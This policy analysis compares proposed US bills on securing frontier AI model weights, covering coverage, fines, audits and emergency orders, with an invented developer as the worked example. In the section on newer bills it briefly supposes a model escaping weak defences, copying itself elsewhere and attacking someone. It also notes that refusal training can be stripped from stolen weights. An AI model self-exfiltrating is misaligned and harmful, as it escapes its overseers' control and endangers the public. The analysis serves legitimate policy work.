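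S. 5061 uses a capability test to determine which models the NSA must be given access to. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" a high level of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Biden's executive order used nearly the same words, but covered modifiable models only if they could "easily" be modified in this way. Without that word, the definition has no obvious limit, since enough extra training could make many ordinary models dangerous. The bill also sets no minimum size for the model or the company.

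The Risk Board at NIST would develop a process for deciding which abilities count, but the bill does not delay the access duty until the board has finished. NIST would have to set up a registry of frontier models within 90 days, a month before the deadline for the board's first meeting. Developers would have to register models before release. They could contest whether a model belonged on the registry, but at first they would have no official test to cite.

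Capability tests may also come too late to protect a model's weights. A developer can run them only after the model exists, and by then a thief may already have a copy. But it can estimate the computing power of a training run before the run starts, and so have defences ready when the first weights exist. A sensible law might use computing power to decide when protection must begin, and capability tests to decide how strong it must become and to cover dangerous models below the computing-power threshold. None of these bills combines the two in this way.

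### Does the duty cover a model nobody has released?

S. 5616 covers a frontier model only if it "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, the bill would not protect a model until launch, though a new model is especially valuable to a rival in the months before then. The sponsors may have added the phrase to exclude foreign models that Americans cannot use.

The literal reading, under which a model is covered only after release, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. Developers would have to evaluate a covered model before release, which would be impossible under that reading. The bill's definition of a developer also applies from the first steps towards a training run, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. A court might avoid the problem by counting the company's own employees as "users".

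Most established developers would probably have a duty to protect an unreleased model. Once a company has one covered model on the market, it would have to follow CISA's standards. Section 7 describes those standards as protecting "artificial intelligence model weights" in general, so CISA could apply them to every model the company is training. It is unclear whether the bill would cover a new company whose first frontier model is still in testing. Congress could settle this by deleting the phrase about users or by adding models that a company intends to release.

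The June draft's definition includes unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". An unreleased model would probably meet that test if a company used it to write software for sale, and the bill's rules on independent assessments expressly apply to internal use. Coverage is less certain for a finished model kept in storage while its developer decides what to do with it.

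The FRONTIER Act leaves another gap during training. Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the weights partway through a run. The Act covers weights only if they belong to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so in a run of 10^27, checkpoints from the first tenth would fall below the threshold. They would be less capable than the finished model, but a thief with enough computing power could continue the training. A careful company would protect these checkpoints anyway, but the bill should require developers to do so.

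### What if the developer publishes the weights?

Some developers let anyone download their weights. Secrecy serves no purpose once a model's weights are public, but the developer can still have a duty to protect them before publication and to protect any other models it keeps private. The word "nonpublic" in the FRONTIER Act has roughly this effect on the security practices in a developer's framework.

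The bill's definition of a critical safety incident lacks that word, so it could also cover unauthorised changes to published weights. A developer might technically have to report that someone had altered a downloaded copy in breach of its licence, which would be pointless. But a report would be very useful if an attacker replaced the official download with a version containing a hidden flaw. The bill could separate the two cases by covering only changes to the copies that a developer keeps or distributes.

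S. 5616 counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, and developers must follow the standards for safeguarding weights. A university that adapted a large open-weight model for medical research could therefore have had to guard weights nearly identical to publicly available ones. CISA might have written an exception, but the bill does not include one.

A company that found its security obligations too expensive could also end them for a particular model by posting the weights online, which would give foreign governments and criminals the copy that the rules were meant to deny them. Commercial developers have a strong reason not to do this, because they would lose control of an expensive product. S. 5616 counts open-source release as deployment, so the Under Secretary could have reviewed the model and forbidden its release. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of a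 model already in use is a "substantial modification". The developer would have to publish a report with any risk assessments it had made under its framework, but it would not need permission.

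## Who would check compliance, and what would happen to a developer that failed?

A developer that neglected the security of its model weights for a year could owe hundreds of millions of dollars under S. 5616, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, or the FRONTIER Act, even if nothing was stolen. It would owe nothing under the playbook bills, section 6601, or Senator Warner's S. 5061. None of these texts requires a government inspector to examine a company's defences, and none clearly lets the government block a release for poor weight security alone.

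Larkmoor is an invented company that sells access to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It takes in $10 billion a year and spends more than that on AI, so it is large enough to be covered by every duty in every text. Under its published rules, only 50 engineers can open the weight files, and software records each copy. In fact, 600 employees can open the files, and nobody keeps records. Managers know this for a year and do nothing. This example assumes that each law is fully in force and that CISA's standards under S. 5616 require the same protections as Larkmoor's own rules.

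| | Has Larkmoor broken the law? | Maximum fine for the year | Could poor security alone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Yes | $365 million | Probably not |
| H.R. 3919, S. 3202 and section 6601 | No | None | No |
| S. 5061 | No | None | No |
| June draft | Yes | $365 million or more | Only by court order, if at all |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yes | $365 million or more | Possibly, if the model is dangerous |

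### Fines and court orders under S. 5616

Larkmoor would violate section 8(c) of S. 5616, which requires developers to implement CISA's standards. The Under Secretary "shall" fine anyone who fails to comply, up to $1 million a day. "Shall" makes a fine mandatory, but the bill sets no minimum, so a token amount would satisfy it.

The Attorney General could also ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". The most useful relief would be an order requiring Larkmoor to revoke the extra 550 employees' access and start keeping records by a fixed date. Executives who defied the order could be punished for contempt of court.

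Someone would have to discover the problem first. Larkmoor would have to report on how it had implemented the standards, but the Commerce office could choose not to check. An honest report would reveal the problem, while anyone who knowingly lied in one could face up to five years in prison, because lying to a federal agency is already a crime. Larkmoor's safest course might be a vague report, and the bill leaves it to the Under Secretary to demand more detail.

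The bill's own prison term, of up to ten years, applies only to people who knowingly deploy a model that the Under Secretary has banned, and Larkmoor's managers have not done that.

### Could the Under Secretary ban Larkmoor's next model?

The Under Secretary could not easily take Larkmoor's current model off the market, because a review begins when a company gives notice that it wants to release a model. The ban therefore mainly threatens Larkmoor's next model.

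Under S. 5616, breaking a security standard is not a ground for banning a model's release. The power to forbid a release is in section 5(e), which requires a finding that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Section 5(d)(2)(C) directs the Under Secretary, during a review, to "ensure" that the developer is complying with every requirement of the act, which would include CISA's standards. Read alone, that provision suggests that a release should wait until Larkmoor fixes its security.

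A court would probably follow section 5(e), because the sponsors told the Under Secretary to review both risk and compliance but made only risk a reason to forbid a release. The Under Secretary would also measure risk by what a model outputs to its users, which weak storage does not change. Under this reading, fines and court orders would still enforce the security duty.

The Under Secretary would have a better argument if the next model were dangerous, for example if it could help someone design a pathogen. If Larkmoor relied on training the model to refuse such requests, a thief with the weights could cheaply remove the refusals, as MIRI pointed out in 2024. The Under Secretary might then find that the training did not sufficiently mitigate the risk. The ban would still depend on what the model could do, so Larkmoor could sell a harmless model even if it guarded the weights just as badly.

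The Attorney General might get around this limit by asking a judge to delay the release until Larkmoor complied. The term "appropriate relief" is broad enough to cover that request, though a judge might hesitate to order a ban that Congress had not empowered the Under Secretary to impose.

### Where Larkmoor would face no penalty

The playbook bills and section 6601 put duties only on the NSA, so Larkmoor could ignore the agency's advice. Subsection (b)(4) of H.R. 3919 contains a question about the government's "substantial involvement" in AI. An official might have cited that question as a sign that Congress expected the government to oversee developers, so subsection (f) provides that nothing in (b)(4) authorises or requires "any regulatory or enforcement action".

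The clause does not mention (b)(5), the request for an analysis of how the government would be involved, which includes the hypothetical government project. The omission probably makes no difference, because requesting an analysis does not give an agency power over private companies.

Ignoring the advice could still hurt Larkmoor if someone later stole the weights, because the thief's lawyers could cite that decision as evidence that Larkmoor had not taken the "reasonable measures" that trade-secret law requires of owners.

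S. 5061 would fine a developer at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, with no upper limit, for putting a frontier model on the market without first giving the NSA access. The fine would not apply to Larkmoor if it gave the NSA access on time but guarded its own copy of the model carelessly.

A developer that withheld its model from the NSA could still avoid the fine. NIST would refer the case to the Attorney General, who would have to give the developer seven days' notice before taking action. The developer could then avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access, though withdrawal would be expensive for a company with millions of customers.

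The fine applies for each day the model is on sale before the developer has obtained the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". A developer that missed the notice period and gave access late might keep being fined until the NSA finished writing that guidance.

### Penalties for breaking a company's own rules

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would require a large developer such as Larkmoor to comply with its published framework. Both set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Obernolte's office describes this as "up to $1M per day", but the text allows more. Larkmoor has broken one rule on access and another on record-keeping. If a court counted those separately, the maximum would be $2 million a day, or $730 million for the year. S. 5616 appears to cap the penalty at $1 million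 a day, however many standards a company violates.

The U.S. Attorney General could sue for the money and for an order to comply, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to the reporting system. This makes enforcement more likely, because a state could still sue if a federal administration friendly to AI companies chose not to. If the federal government did sue, its case would take priority.

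Larkmoor could stop the fines from growing by rewriting its framework to say that 600 employees may open the files, if the government's minimum requirements allowed it. It would still owe fines for the past year.

Private auditors would do most of the checking. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act could easily count the people with access. But the compliance audit is annual, so if managers stopped enforcing the rules just after an audit, the lapse could last most of a year before the next one. The bill also sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit.

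The finding might then not reach the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue. Larkmoor could redact its audit report to protect its cybersecurity, and a passage about badly guarded weights would be an obvious one to remove. The Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy, but the Attorney General is entitled only to the redacted one. The two officials could presumably talk to each other. Larkmoor is also large enough to need an independent verification organization (IVO), whose reports the Attorney General could see in full.

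An IVO that missed the problem would face little risk from lawsuits. Both House texts protect IVOs from claims over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might take the work without this protection, but the protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

The June draft has two further weaknesses. Its duties would begin a year after enactment and expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so they would bind developers for only about two years. It also bars governments from using information that a company provides to CAISI "to regulate" the activity the information concerns. CAISI's listed tasks include receiving audit results and referring matters for prosecution, so this bar was almost certainly not meant to keep those results out of court, but Larkmoor's lawyers would still argue that it does.

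### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. That criticism is fair when it comes to stopping a model, but the bill's fines don't require an event.

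Poor weight security might be enough to justify an order if the model were dangerous. Under the bill, catastrophic risk can come from how a developer stores a model, even if nobody has stolen the weights. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a badly guarded model that could help build a weapon arguably creates a present risk. The Secretary could also tie an order to security measures, for example by forbidding Larkmoor to run the model until it had cut the number of people with access.

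The Secretary's power to issue orders covers development, deployment and internal use, but not storage. The Secretary would therefore have to argue that running the model creates the risk, perhaps because it keeps the weights on machines connected to the internet. Larkmoor could reply that switching off the model would leave the weights on the same disks, accessible to the same 600 people. Adding "storage" to section 8 would resolve this dispute.

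The Secretary could quickly issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. As in S. 5616, prison would be a punishment for defying the government, and no bill would imprison anyone for weak security itself.

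Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A later administration that thought the storage of a model's weights posed such a risk could not use another law to restrict the model.

By contrast, the July bill prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model unless it has filed a form listing its owners, offices and contacts and has paid a fee. Larkmoor could meet both requirements without securing its weights. The penalty for missing paperwork is $10,000 a day.

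### The newer bills

According to Hashim and colleagues, the three bills under discussion in December 2026 would all give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the most pressure on Larkmoor, because the company would need approval before each release. Larkmoor would have to fix its defences or stop launching products if approval required secure storage, but it could pass with its files unguarded if approval depended only on tests of the model.

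Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would work inside the company and have a good chance of noticing who had access to the weights. But their job would be to test models, so someone would have to ask them to check how the weights were stored as well. Because of the 18-month delay, Larkmoor would violate almost none of the bill's requirements if the company's year of neglect began when the president signed it.

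The same draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Larkmoor might have to pay if its model got past the company's weak defences, copied itself elsewhere and attacked someone. It is less clear that the company would be liable if someone stole the model and deliberately used it for an attack.

If Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps the penalties of the July version, Larkmoor would still have to pay for breaking its own framework.

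### How much would the fines hurt?

Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. $365 million is about 0.7% of that. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for OpenAI.

The same fine could put a smaller developer out of business. A company just above the July bill's lower revenue threshold takes in about $17 million a year, so the maximum fine would be more than 20 times its annual revenue. Regulators would presumably ask for less, but a cap set as a share of revenue would still deter large companies better without threatening to bankrupt small ones.

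The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Suppose proper security would cost Larkmoor $150 million a year, and its managers see a one-in-four chance that the government will discover the neglect and impose the full $365 million. The expected fine is about $91 million, so neglect looks cheaper. If good audits raise the chance to four in five, the expected fine rises to $292 million, which is more than security would cost.

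Blocking a release would be a much stronger threat than fines. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose more from four days without sales than from a year of maximum fines. The size of that loss is a good reason to let regulators hold back a model until its owner secures the weights, but also to define the power carefully, since a mistaken order would be very expensive.

### What happened under other security rules

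From the end of 2017, Defense Department contracts required companies that held sensitive military information to meet 110 security requirements, but for years the department mostly relied on the companies to assess themselves. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow the rules, including basic ones such as using strong passwords. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant hired by the company later put the score at −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure for almost a year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a fraud case.

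The department announced a certification programme in 2019 to replace some of this self-assessment with outside checks, but only began putting it into contracts in November 2025. Much of that six-year delay, a long time in AI, came from rewriting the programme after contractors complained about its cost.

Electricity companies have had binding federal cybersecurity standards since 2008. An industry-funded body writes the standards, a federal regulator approves them, and auditors visit companies to check compliance. The law allows fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation, but actual penalties are far lower. One of the largest, in 2019, was $10 million for 127 violations by a utility that press reports identified as Duke Energy. An AI bill with a $1 million daily maximum might also lead to fines far below the limit.

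It is hard to tell how much safer those standards have made the grid. Regulators found and corrected many weaknesses, which is some evidence that inspections work. But in February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into American infrastructure companies, including energy companies, and had stayed in some networks for at least five years. The agencies did not name the victims, so some may have been outside the federal standards. Still, rules that stop ordinary attackers may do little against the states that the AI bills' sponsors worry about most.

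Pipelines show what can happen when the government relies on guidance alone. For a decade, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines. In May 2021 criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's network through an old account that needed only a password, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast for several days. Colonial had earlier put off a voluntary federal review of its defences. TSA issued its first binding order within three weeks of the attack. It added detailed technical rules in July, but companies found them too rigid, and a year later the agency replaced many of them with goals each company could meet in its own way.

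### Guidance or mandate?

Guidance would not fix the problems at Larkmoor, whose managers already know about them, but it could greatly help a company that wants to protect its weights and does not know how a foreign intelligence agency would attack. Congress could adopt both policies because they address different failures, but so far it has enacted only guidance.

A bill that gives an agency clear powers and a deadline, as the FRONTIER Act does for its minimum requirements, could work faster than guidance with no deadline. Speed is usually the main argument for guidance, because an agency can publish it without writing regulations or defending them in court. But the NSA, which had no deadline, has published nothing under section 6601 after nearly a year. TSA took three weeks to impose binding requirements on pipeline companies, though it already had the legal power to act and a disaster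 had just occurred.

A mandate needs people who can enforce it. GAO found that the TSA branch responsible for pipeline security had shrunk to a single employee in 2014. S. 5616 would have authorised $50 million for its new office, and the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI. The July bill contains no such authorisation, although it would create a new Under Secretary to write regulations, license auditors and review incident reports. Companies would pay their private auditors, which would reduce the burden on the government, but the government would still need staff who can tell a good security audit from a bad one.

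Binding rules can also lead staff to spend their time documenting passwords and policies while attackers look for whatever the rules leave out. The MORSECORP case suggests that outside checks help, but even an accurate score of 110 would not prove that a company could keep out a foreign state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better method for physical security at power plants. It defines the kind of attacker a plant must withstand and tests the guards with a mock assault at least once every three years. An AI law could similarly define an attacker and require testers to try to reach the weights, but none of the bills does this.

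New companies would find a mandate harder to afford. A start-up with 80 employees needs much the same locks, logs and monitoring as a company of 5,000, because its weight files are just as easy to copy. Strict standards could therefore protect large developers from competition. Companies that sell secure data-centre space could spread the cost across several small developers. Exempting small companies altogether would be riskier, because thieves would have an easier target.

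AI developers have more reason than most businesses to guard their most valuable files, which probably explains why the leading ones have security teams at all. The case against any mandate rests on this incentive. But Colonial lost money every day that its pipeline was shut, and defence contractors could lose their contracts, yet both neglected simple precautions. Security costs money now, while a theft may never happen or be discovered. Investors and customers cannot easily see which developer has been careful, so a company gains little in the market by spending more than its rivals.

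Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued in their September letter to the Senate that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. Larkmoor's customers would have read that 50 engineers could open the weights and, without an outside check, would have had no reason to doubt it.
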